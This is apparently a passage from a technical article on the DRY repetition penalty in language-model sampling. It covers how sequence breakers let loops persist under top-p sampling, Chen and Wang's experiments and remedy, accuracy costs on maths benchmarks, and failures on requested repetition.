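Breakers also let some loops continue. In a JSON record such as {"city": "Paris"}, quotation marks and colons keep every match short, so the penalty stops growing however often the record repeats. Chen and Wang calculated when this makes a loop impossible for a model to leave. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 90 percent. If the token that continues the loop reaches 90 percent by itself, it is the only one the sampler can choose.

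Suppose a loop never has more than six tokens in a row without a breaker. The longest possible match before a candidate is then five tokens, so DRY can subtract at most 4.3 logits. A probability of 90 percent corresponds to log-odds of 2.2, so each token in the loop keeps at least that probability if its log-odds are at least 6.5 before the penalty. Most of the eleven models passed that level in the experiment with 200 repeats.

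Chen and Wang confirmed the limit by inserting colons into repeated text. With a colon after every six tokens, 61 percent of the loops that had locked under top-p sampling stayed locked under DRY, compared with only 0.2 percent with a colon after every eight. In free generation with six models, 199 loops occurred despite DRY, and none had more than seven tokens in a row without a breaker.

Their remedy adds a second penalty, which ignores breakers and grows with the number of times the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens. Across 1,800 structured outputs from the five models in the duplicate test, this cut the number with loops from 167 under DRY to 34, and the number that looped until the length limit from 150 to zero. Isolated duplicates were harder to remove. DRY lowered the duplicate rate in all five models, but the rate still ranged from 2.1 to 26.3 percent, and the extra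 penalty lowered it only slightly more in four of them.

Chen and Wang also found that DRY lowered smaller models' accuracy on GSM8K and a harder maths test by 2.5 to 14.2 points. They attribute the loss to the way derivations constantly reuse the same expressions. Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss when they tested a 70-billion-parameter model. Model size may not be the only reason the results differ, since Chen and Wang let DRY search 4,096 tokens back, compared with 1,024 in Weidmann and colleagues' main tests.

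The drawback is clearest when the user wants a repeat. Chen and Wang asked models to copy a sentence several times or to write the same chorus after every verse. With ordinary sampling, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 95 percent of the time and Qwen3-4B 91 percent. With DRY, those rates fell to 10 and 12 percent. Any suppression inside these models rarely stopped them from repeating text on request, but DRY penalises a repeated sequence whether or not the user asked for it.
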